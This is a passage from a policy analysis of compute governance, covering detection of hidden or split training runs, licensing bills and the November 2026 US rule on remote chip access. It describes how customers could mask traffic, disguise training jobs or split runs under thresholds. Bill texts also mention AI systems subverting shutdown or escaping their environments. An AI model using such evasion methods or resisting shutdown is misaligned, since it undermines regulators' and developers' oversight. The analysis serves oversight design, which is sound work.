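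Splitting the training of one model across several companies used to be impractical. Each site trains its own copy on different data, and the sites have to keep combining their results over slow connections. Newer methods let them do so less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that these methods make such splitting significantly more feasible, but that it is uncertain how likely anyone is to attempt it. A provider might notice traffic between its customer's chips and an outside address. According to the paper, however, detection would likely be hard unless providers share information, and customers could probably mask the traffic pattern.

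An aggregation rule would address the problem when orders are placed. Every provider would report each large order to the central register, which would add up all orders from a customer and its affiliates (companies under common ownership) over the past twelve months. After the first three orders, the total would be 9 × 10^25. When the fourth provider reported its order, the total would pass 10^26, and that provider would have to ask for a permit before supplying anything. The three earlier providers would already have supplied their chips, so the register should also notify them that the total has passed 10^26.

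The rule misses customers with undocumented affiliations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that a cloud company's different customers may all be acting for one party. That assumption makes sense when checking on a hostile state but would be odd to apply to ordinary businesses. The register also contains nothing from providers in countries that don't take part. A run that lasts longer than twelve months could avoid the rule because its early months drop out of the total, but few developers would want to train that slowly.

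It also covers far too much computing. At 40% utilization, about 7,900 H100-class chips do 10^26 FLOP in a year, whatever they are working on. A company that rents 8,000 chips to answer its users' questions and never trains anything would cross the threshold every year. The permit office would have to handle applications from all such companies unless somebody separated training from other work.

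### What the register reveals

The register would list the dates, sites and sizes of the largest AI projects in the country. A competitor could use it to guess the timing and size of a new model, and a foreign intelligence service would learn which data centers to attack. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes a secure, privacy-preserving exchange of information among providers, but acknowledges that sharing details of customers' training runs is commercially sensitive and may raise antitrust problems. Cloud companies are competitors, and antitrust authorities investigate the sharing of this kind of customer information among competitors.

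Reporting to an authority avoids some of that, since providers never see one another's entries. A provider would submit an order and be told whether it needs a permit. Even that answer can reveal purchases from other providers. If an order of 3 × 10^25 FLOP needs a permit, the provider can conclude that the customer has bought at least 7 × 10^25 FLOP elsewhere. The token in the table reveals more, because it shows Provider B what the developer is buying from Provider A. The authority could instead issue a separate token for each provider and keep the total to itself.

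Privacy is less of an issue because data-protection law mostly protects people, and these customers are companies. Foreign customers may still object to a government holding the register. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers report to the customer's own government, which would exchange some of the information with the US government. The register would then be split among several countries, and a developer with orders in three of them could stay below the threshold in each until the governments compared their figures.

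### Recognizing training without reading the data

The company with 8,000 chips can tell its provider that it uses them only to serve users. The provider can't read the company's code or data to check this, but it can monitor how the machines behave. Heim and colleagues describe how a provider might do this. It lists the types of cluster it offers that are big enough for frontier training, collects records of known jobs on them, and uses these records to train software that sorts jobs into categories. Large customers declare what they are doing, the software compares each declaration with the machines' behavior, and staff look into the unclear cases. Servers that exchange a lot of data with one another usually belong to the same job, so the provider can also see roughly where a job begins and ends, count its chips and hours, and estimate its size.

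When Heim and colleagues wrote, the best evidence for such software came from tests in which nobody was trying to hide anything. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 162 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the data-center B200, and recorded nine measurements every second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers numerical precision too unreliable for telling training from serving users, although training is sometimes thought to need more precise numbers.

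The software was 98.2% accurate, but it wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that weren't training. If a provider had 1,000 large rentals and ten of them were training runs, the software would flag nearly all ten along with about 30 other rentals, so compliance staff would find that about three in four flags were wrong. A provider can set the software to flag only the clearest cases, but it would then miss more training runs, and Rahman and Tajdari expect providers and regulators to prefer different settings. Accuracy dropped sharply on the hardest of the deliberately disguised jobs, in the worst case to less than half. The tests also used machines with at most eight chips, whereas a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

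These figures also matter for detecting a run split among providers. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the case for detecting such a run depends on each provider recognizing the training on its own chips. If the four providers all mistake their share for chatbot traffic, a register that counts only training will show a total of zero.

Whether the readings can be trusted depends on who controls the machine. Usually the provider controls its basic software, so a customer can't easily tamper with the readings. But some large customers rent "bare metal", meaning they install and run all the software themselves, and the readings may then reach the provider only through the customer's own programs. If the developer owns the data center, a regulator likewise has to rely on readings from the developer. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*,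 therefore measured from outside, with a probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200 chip. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of job, they separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training is recognizable mainly because the chip updates the model's parameters in each step, which doesn't happen when a model only answers questions.

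Putting a probe on each of 29,000 chips would be a lot of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the same kind of evidence in the power supply of a whole building. Training chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power consumption rises and falls with them. From five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. All of the data was simulated. The method detects a regular rhythm, so any other job with a similar rhythm would also set it off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more sceptical of power readings and says that without other signals they can't distinguish AI training from climate simulations or financial modelling.

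Hiding a training run from such a meter can take much more compute. In small-scale tests, the only disguise that defeated the method of Kimpson and colleagues required 93 to 267% more compute to get an equally good model. Even then, a day of readings exposed at least 87% of the disguised runs. If those percentages held at full scale, the run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would grow to between 2.3 and 4.4 × 10^26. A register that counts all compute, whatever its purpose, would record this much larger total.

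The stage at Provider B may be harder to recognize than the main training. Developers now do much of their refining through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and learns from their scores. Producing answers is the same work as serving users, so a provider might see long stretches that look like an ordinary chatbot service, with short bursts of training in between. Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test reinforcement learning, but some of their disguised jobs also mixed training with serving. On the hardest of these, software that had learned from the other disguises recognized the training in 48 to 88% of cases. Adding a check for the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%.

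### The approved run and the run on the chips

Suppose the developer promised in its safety plan to leave certain biological research out of the training data. The authority approves the run on that basis, but the developer includes the research anyway. Provider A finds a valid signature, the right customer and enough allowance. The run uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP on 29,000 chips, ends on schedule and shows the power pattern of a large training run. The token proves only that the authority approved a run of this size by this developer, so Provider A can't tell from it whether the run on the chips is the one that was approved.

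Baker and colleagues separate the problem of confirming that an organization's declared computing took place as described from that of confirming that it did no large-scale computing it didn't declare. Checking tokens and counting FLOP help with undeclared runs at known data centers. For declared runs, the verifier needs to know about the model, the code and the data. One approach is to repeat parts of the training on separate, trusted computers and see whether the results match. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to do this and to guard against cheating, but many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attack. The parts of their scheme that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs and staff interviews, are the closest to being ready.

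Some modern chips have a protected area that can certify what code or data a customer used without showing it to the provider. Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers might use this to prove to a regulator that a particular dataset was or wasn't used in training, but nobody had fully tested it in commercial operation.

In the meantime, a permit office could take the simpler step of requiring the developer to save the model's state every day, along with a record of the data used since the day before, and to send the authority a hash of both. The hash would not reveal the contents, but it would expose any later change to the record. If an employee reported the biological data, or if the finished model showed more knowledge of biology than it should, an inspector could demand the saved files, check them against the hashes and repeat a day's training. Repeating a full day on Provider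 A's 29,000 chips would take about 10^24 FLOP, or some $700,000 of computing at the price used above, so the inspector would probably repeat only an hour.

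## Bills that would require a licence to train, 2024 to 2026

A compute permit needs a law that makes large training runs illegal without approval, and no legislature has passed one. Several groups have drafted such a law, and two members of Congress introduced one in September 2026. Most of these texts give the compute provider little or nothing to do, since a law can require a developer to hold a licence without requiring anyone to ask for it.

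### Licences before training

The Center for AI Policy, a research organization that worked with Congress on AI risk, offered congressional offices a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, to use in whole or in part (*Model Legislation*, 2024). The proposal combined permits for advanced AI with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. In the outline, permitting and hardware monitoring are separate policies. Monitoring would help the office find chips whose owners had no permit, but the outline does not require cloud companies to ask customers for a permit before supplying compute, so the office would have to check for itself.

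*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, proposes duties for compute providers. The group's briefing for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, describes the licences. National AI safety institutes would become independent regulators. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP and have to submit a plan for limiting the risks, including a procedure for shutting the system down. A cloud company or data center that can do more than 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence and have to track its hardware and know its customers. Anyone building on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the new product added significant capabilities.

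The briefing lists forbidden systems but not grounds for refusing a licence. An applicant whose plan pointed toward a forbidden system could expect a refusal. The list covers systems that surpass human intelligence at general tasks, systems that can escape the environment their developer assigned them, AI that improves or develops other AI, and any system whose developer can't make a robust argument that the system won't use its dangerous capabilities. A developer that broke these prohibitions could lose its licences and face criminal prosecution, and the regulator could delete its systems.

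ControlAI's plan would require compute providers to hold a licence and know who their customers are. It stops short of a compute permit because the briefing doesn't require providers to see a customer's training licence before renting out chips. Adding one sentence to the conditions of the compute licence would fix this. California's SB 1047 had the same gap.

The line of 10^17 FLOP per second is lower than it looks:

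10^17 ÷ 10^15 = 100 chips of the H100 class

At 40% utilization, a hundred such chips would need about eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP. A developer that wanted to finish in nine months would need about 1,100, so the regulator could raise the threshold tenfold and still cover every site that could complete a run by itself in that time. The low threshold makes it harder to spread a run over many small sites, but it also requires licences for many companies and universities that will never train anything large.

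The third text is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in Congress on September 23, 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently forbid "artificial superintelligence" and immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such a system. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a further approval before release, and a power to order that a system be disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative.

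Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares the penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. People who try to violate or get around the bill would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". According to Tom's Guide, the prison term would apply to company decision-makers and outsiders who acted recklessly, and a company could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets.

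The summary contains no grounds for refusing a charter. The department would presumably set them in its rules. The closest thing to a guide is the list of capabilities it would have to find and remove, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks.

The summary and the press accounts don't mention any duty on compute providers either. The ban and penalties apply to any "person or entity", so they might reach a cloud company that knowingly helped a developer evade the pause. But a provider that rented out 2,900 H100-class chips for a hundred days, enough for 10^25 FLOP, would not have to ask whether the customer had a charter.

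This omission may not matter much for the best-known American developers, who can hardly train a frontier model in secret and whose executives would not risk 20 years in prison. It matters more for a foreign company renting American chips. Its executives may never enter the United States, and the provider is the only party that an American court can easily reach.

### Training allowed until an order stops it

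Other bills would let developers train without permission. The U.S. *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July, would allow this for runs of any size. The bill defines a developer as "large" if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year. The framework would have to cover how the company decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, but not how it decides whether to begin training.

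The bill would license auditors rather than training. The Commerce Department would issue licences to "independent verification organizations" to assess the biggest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. An organization could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

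Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's training, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed routes, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order of up to 45 days based on preliminary evidence. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who knew of the order and deliberately broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

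A suspension order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone else taking part in the suspended activity. That would probably include a cloud company hosting the training run, though a court might have to decide. The provider could then supply compute freely until an order arrived, when it would have to stop, much as if it were checking a revocation list each day.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of Congress introduced at about the same time as the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop running a model or to cut off users. The Secretary could act only after an incident, such as a system's unintended conduct killing ten people, a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or a loss of control. The bill covers companies that sell access to their models and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.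 These companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and report an incident within 15 days, and would face a penalty of $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The Secretary could not stop a training run, so the bill gives no role to providers that rent out chips for training.

Anthropic has proposed its own draft bill, in which a court would order the halt. A judge is harder for a president to pressure than a cabinet secretary, but would need to hear evidence and argument from both sides, which takes time.

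The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, falls between the two approaches. Developers could train without approval but would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. LegisLetter's bill summary, *S. 2938*, gives the threshold as 10^26 operations and notes that publishing an open model counts as release. The provision that comes closest to compute providers only requires the department to draw up a plan that includes proposals for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud inputs.

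### When the regulator is slow or mistaken

The developer in the last section wants to use 29,000 H100-class chips for 120 days. If it needs a licence and the regulator is slow, the run is delayed, which costs about $700,000 a day if the developer is already renting the chips.

The Sanders and Casar bill is an extreme case, because its pause ends only when the department is ready, and the sponsors' summary sets no deadline. If Congress cut the department's budget or the president left its posts empty, the pause would last longer without anyone voting to extend it, and few government departments have all their posts filled.

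A legislature could address slow permit decisions by setting a deadline after which an application counts as approved. This protects the developer, but an overloaded office would approve applications without reviewing them, so the permit would become only a notice. The provider would also need a way to confirm that the deadline had passed, perhaps a dated receipt that the authority signs when the application arrives. ControlAI would allow automatic approval only for software built on a model that already has a licence.

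If a regulator is slow to issue a suspension order, the developer loses nothing, because the run continues and is over in 120 days. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require an accident first, but the Secretary must find that catastrophe is present or impending. There may be little evidence for that while a model is still in training and nobody has used it. The best evidence would probably be the developer's own tests of the half-trained model. So in practice the power would apply mostly to finished models.

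That may be early enough if the model stays on the developer's machines, since the Secretary could still forbid its release and its use inside the company. It is too late if somebody has stolen the parameters or the developer has published them. An order to the developer doesn't affect copies of an open model on other people's computers.

A mistaken suspension can be expensive. At $700,000 a day, a 45-day suspension would cost about $32 million and a 90-day final order would add $63 million, which together exceed the $84 million the chips would cost for the whole run. The developer could ask for an administrative hearing, but the Secretary would choose the hearing officer, and no court could block the provisional order before a final one. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to appeal and the Secretary five days to decide. The order would stay in force in the meantime,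 and the bill sets no limit on how long it lasts. Anthropic's court-ordered halt looks better on this point because the developer would presumably get its hearing before losing the run.

A licensing regulator's mistakes are hard to see. If it wrongly refuses a permit, nobody finds out what the model would have been like. A developer that is wrongly approved has a valid permit, so the provider supplies the chips without further questions, and everyone involved can point to the approval afterwards. A law that licenses training therefore also needs a way to stop a run. The Center for AI Policy's model bill had both permits and emergency powers.

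The choice between licences and suspension orders depends mostly on whether danger can be detected in time. If tests during and after training reliably reveal it, an attentive regulator can issue a suspension order in time, without holding up dozens of harmless runs. If the danger can appear suddenly, or a thief can take the model before anyone has tested it, only a decision made before training comes early enough. But officials know least about the model at that point, so a licence would have to rest mainly on what they can inspect in advance, such as the developer's security and its plans for stopping the run.

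### Developers that own their data centers

A licence requirement applies to developers whether they own or rent their chips, whereas a compute permit only works if a provider checks it, and some of the largest developers don't rent from a provider.

A law that required compute providers to check their customers' permits would not cover Grok, because SpaceX trains its Grok models in its own data centers. SpaceX would have to check the permit of an outside customer such as Anthropic before providing capacity, but could start a Grok run of the same size without showing a permit.

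Google is a little different because its cloud business could ask Google DeepMind for a permit much as it would ask an outside customer. But both report to the same chief executive, and a cloud manager would probably be reluctant to hold up the company's most important project over a missing permit. Heim and colleagues had this kind of conflict in mind when they argued against exempting internal use.

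One remedy is to register large clusters, whoever owns them. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report both advanced models and large computing clusters. The Center for AI Policy supported the proposal and urged Congress to authorize it explicitly. A bill in Congress, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, defines a "covered data center" by the maximum computing capacity of the machines at one site, so the definition can cover SpaceX's buildings as well as a cloud company's.

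Through registration, the regulator learns where a large run could take place. It could then compare the register with the permits it has issued, and ask the owner of a 29,000-chip site with no permit what the chips are used for. The answer would still come from the developer, so the regulator would need an inspector, or power readings of the kind described above, to check it.

Licensing the operator gives the regulator more leverage. Under ControlAI's plan, SpaceX would need a compute licence for its data centers as well as a training licence for Grok. If it trained without approval, it could also lose the compute licence and the rent it collects from Anthropic and Google. A company with outside customers has more to lose than one that uses all its chips itself. Meta may have less rental income to lose, but losing the right to run its own data centers would still be serious.

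At data centers that developers own, the law could have an outsider do the checks that a provider would normally do. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verification organizations could check the permit, count the compute and report any difference from what the permit allows to the authority. The bill doesn't give them this job, and they would need access to the machines, which developers would resist.

Sanders also introduced a blunter bill in March, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress enacts a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The ban would apply regardless of who owns the building or what it is for. Existing data centers, including all those that trained the current models, could continue to operate as before.

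### Where to draw the line

ControlAI and the Sanders and Casar bill would require a licence for training runs at 10^25 operations. By CSIS's count in May 2026, that threshold would have covered about eighteen models, six times as many as a threshold of 10^26. The compute for a run at 10^25 costs only about $7 million, which many start-ups and some universities could afford.

The difference between the thresholds looks smaller when measured in time. If the compute in leading runs keeps growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the frontier moves from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 17 months. Keep the Future Human's *Appendix B* sets its limit at 10^27, above every run known by mid-2026. Under its plan, the US government would first ask companies to stop new runs above that size, then bring in oversight and licensing within about a year. At the same growth rate, leading runs would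 go from the size of Grok 4's to 10^27 in about five months. A lower threshold would therefore give regulators some time to practise on models that are probably less dangerous, but they would have to process many more applications.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend a mechanism for updating any threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the 10^26 threshold at least every two years and could raise it but not lower it. That is odd, because the same passage directs officials to take account of more efficient algorithms, which let developers reach a dangerous capability with less compute. If somebody trained a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP that could help design a biological weapon, officials would need an act of Congress to bring it under the law, whereas the EU's AI Office could act by itself.

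The Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars, covering systems whose compute would cost more than $100 million at current market prices. The threshold rises in FLOP terms as chips get cheaper, and it also depends on which price is used. The $70 million estimate for 10^26 FLOP implies about $1 per chip-hour, which would put the threshold at 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. At the median on-demand price for an H100 in August 2026, $3.38 an hour, it would be only about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide which price counts. Providers could use the threshold to check whether an order needs a permit only if the government published a conversion to FLOP.

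Many thresholds date from a time when a model's abilities came mainly from the first, largest stage of training. A law that counted only that stage would now miss the growing share of compute that goes into reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER Act counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. It sets no minimum like the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest.

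Counting the compute used to train the starting model closes one gap but creates a new problem for the provider. Suppose a company downloads an open model that somebody else trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, then rents 3 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the company appears to have trained a frontier model under the bill, although it paid for just over a quarter of the compute. Its provider sees only an order for 30% of the 10^26 FLOP threshold. A permit law that counts this way would have to make customers declare which model they are starting from, because the provider can't tell from its billing records.

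The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses, much as American law regulates banks and insurers whose products change quickly. A company's spending is easier to establish than the size of each of its training runs, and the use of reinforcement learning does not change this. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach by testing revenue and spending. However, this approach can miss new companies. A laboratory with rich investors can train a very large model before it has any revenue, and the Kill Switch Act would not cover it. A provider counting FLOP would notice that customer, which is a good argument for keeping a compute threshold at the provider even in a law that otherwise regulates companies.

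Definitions based on capability come closest to what people fear, but they are the hardest to apply before a model exists. Sanders and Casar have described their ban in two ways. Their one-page summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that a user could easily modify to do so. Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it more narrowly as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Stan reports that the bill also defines it as a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. One could argue that existing chatbots already match an ordinary person across a broad range of tasks, so the summary's wording, taken literally, might ban products that millions of people use.

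The narrower wording still leaves open whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert, and how to count domains. Violations would carry prison terms, and American criminal law has to tell people what it forbids, so a court would want clearer answers. The alternative definition, a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, describes the danger itself, but nobody could test for it safely.

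A compute provider can't apply either definition because it can't know what a model will be able to do, but it can count operations. A law could therefore use FLOP to decide who has to apply for a licence and capability to decide what the authority refuses, roughly as the Sanders and Casar bill and ControlAI's plan do.

### Prospects after the midterms

Before the elections, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the Sanders and Casar bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Boston 25 News cites one of the main arguments against sweeping restrictions, that the United States would slow down while China carried on. Sanders answers that the two countries would have to agree on limits, as Reagan and Gorbachev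 did on nuclear weapons. The bill would make such agreements a goal of American foreign policy.

Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats then won both chambers in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona responded by calling for a pause, a federal regulator and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The Senate bill, S. 5493, and its House companion, H.R. 10538, were still in committee. Both lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

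A majority will not be enough, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. Landes doubts that Democrats would unite behind 20-year prison sentences. Trump remains president until January 2029, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A law that requires a licence to train looks very unlikely before then, unless a serious accident changes people's minds. The new majority can hold hearings and work on the text, which needs improvement.

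Local governments may act sooner, though for other reasons. Landes cites a count of about 45 local ballot measures on data centers at the midterms, including about 33 restrictive ones that passed. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills and noise. These votes give towns a say over where developers build, but towns are unlikely to ask what a company intends to train.

The FRONTIER Act also has to start again in January, but it probably has a better chance of a presidential signature because it has a Republican sponsor and would not require a licence to train. If it passes in its present form, its suspension orders will be the government's only way to restrict a frontier developer because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section. As written, it conflicts with the Kill Switch Act. It would also make it harder for a later administration to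 base a permit scheme on older emergency powers, so Congress would probably have to write one into law.

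## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

Since November 19, 2026, an export rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has required data centers outside the United States to have an American licence before they give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power from advanced chips. As under a compute permit scheme, a provider needs permission before it supplies capacity above a threshold. But the need for permission depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and the rule doesn't require anyone to review a training run.

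The rule closes a gap that Egan and Heim described in 2023, which let Chinese companies rent chips they were not allowed to buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of AI chips, and companies built data centers there to sell computing power to China. A BIS rule of October 2023 had barred exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not state whether renting out the chips counted. BIS now maintains that renting did count, which would make some of those rentals illegal from the start. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the 2023 requirement applies, for example, where the Chinese company uses more than half of a data center's compute, and that BIS expects violators to report themselves.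 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's account of the past "contestable".

Reports date the rule differently because it came out in stages. BIS (2026) dated its press release Sunday, November 15. The text went on public display on November 16, and the Federal Register published it on November 19, the day it took effect. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS takes comments until January 19, 2027. The press release also credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue it.

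### What needs a licence

The main provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP (total processing performance) is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips.

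These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under an American arms embargo. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the list has 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Haiti, Lebanon and the Central African Republic, which are under embargo for reasons unrelated to AI. A Lebanese bank that rented enough chips in Norway would therefore also need a licensed provider.

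BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer that needs its own licence, even if the chips stay in the same racks. Otherwise, a data center could import chips for local customers and rent them to a Chinese company a month later. The requirement binds whoever has the chips, including an operator that played no part in importing them (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026). For that operator, the rule works much like a ban on allocating compute without permission.

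According to National Law Review (2026), a company that ships covered chips without a licence must tell the recipient that switching to the restricted use later would need BIS's approval. BIS reviews applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply unless BIS decides otherwise. It can also notify individual companies in writing that particular items or destinations need a licence.

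### How much compute 12 million TPP is

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips of the H100 class

The Vanguard USA relays a similar figure from TechCrunch, about 750. At 40% utilization, 760 chips would do this much work in a year (3.15 × 10^7 seconds):

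760 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

Chips with a total TPP at the threshold would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The 29,000 chips that could finish it in a hundred days have a total TPP of about 460 million, 38 times the threshold. The licence requirement therefore starts far below the scale of the runs that most permit proposals cover. It is also stricter than the last American attempt. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, let companies export more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a licence.

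Renting enough chips to meet the threshold costs roughly $7 million a year at $1 per chip-hour, or $22 million at the August on-demand price of $3.38. A medium-sized Chinese software company could reach the threshold by running a popular chatbot.

The rule sets its threshold by computing speed, whereas the AI Act and SB 53 set theirs by total computation. A customer with 800 chips is above the threshold on the first day, even if it keeps them for only a week. This makes the provider's job easier, because the contract shows how many chips the customer gets, and there is no need to estimate utilization or keep a running total. The provider also doesn't have to distinguish training from serving users, since BIS wants to control both. The drawback is that many rentals need a licence even though they have nothing to do with training a frontier model.

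### Counting linked data centers as one

The rule adds up the access that restricted companies get at one data center or across "linked data centers", which are sites connected by a physical or digital network that lets them work together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Suppose an operator rents 300 chips to a Chinese company at each of three linked sites. Each site supplies about 4.7 million TPP, well under the threshold, but the combined access is about 14 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence.

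Operators have other reasons to link sites. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing the space and electricity available in one place, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join distant buildings. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes two commercial data centers 83 kilometres apart, connected by twelve strands of optical fibre, that customers see as one cluster. A pair like that in Malaysia would clearly count as linked.

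Most cases will be less clear. Law firms summarize the definition differently: Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and Morrison Foerster list sharing resources, balancing workloads *and* replicating data, while Katten writes *or*. If replicating data is enough, a cloud company that backs up one site at another may have linked the two, and perhaps its whole network abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear whether an operator must add up what it supplies to separate restricted customers. If so, ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with a hundred chips each would together count as about 16 million TPP. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping compute for these customers apart from the rest, which would make it easier to count.

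The definition works best against splitting when a single operator spreads one customer over several buildings, and much less well when a customer rents from several unrelated operators. That customer could join the operators' sites with its own software, and the sites might then meet the definition. But an operator needs a licence only if it has knowledge, and no operator would know about the others, since there is no central register it could check.

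The low threshold is more effective against this kind of splitting. A Chinese developer that rented 750 chips from each provider, just under the threshold, would need 39 providers for a hundred-day run of 10^26 FLOP, and 15 if the run took nine months. Heim and colleagues made the same argument about the tenfold jump between model generations, and it is stronger here because the threshold is so far below the frontier. Four providers would be enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP, though, and nothing in the rule would reveal it.

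### When missing information counts as knowledge

Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on what it knows, which gives it a reason not to ask. BIS uses the same broad definition of "knowledge" as in its 2024 cloud proposal, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the new rule adds a duty to ask. A supplier must get enough information about how a foreign data center screens its customers, including how it finds out whether persons in the listed countries own or control them. If the data center refuses or can't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt before the sale or get a licence.

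The presumption counts silence against the people who could supply the missing information. Without it, BIS would have to prove what a chip dealer in Singapore knew about a tenant in Johor, which it could rarely do. A permit scheme could use a similar presumption for training runs split among providers. If a customer orders 3 × 10^25 FLOP and won't say what other compute it has under contract, the law could require the provider to presume that the order is part of a run above the threshold and ask for a permit. Honest customers who treat their suppliers as a trade secret would object, but the law could let them give the information to the authority instead.

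A rental can count even if the customer itself is unrestricted. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer lists three such situations: the customer trains models for a company from a listed country, takes part in training them, or merely provides models to such a company. Suppose a Dutch software company rents 2,000 chips in Singapore and uses them to sell an AI service to a Chinese carmaker. The operator in Singapore may need a licence if it knows this, but its existing contract probably gives it no right to ask. The law firm therefore expects operators to rewrite their contracts with customers, and perhaps customers to rewrite contracts with their own clients. It is unclear whether all 2,000 chips would count toward the threshold or only those that serve the carmaker.

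### The 90 days and the recommender exemption

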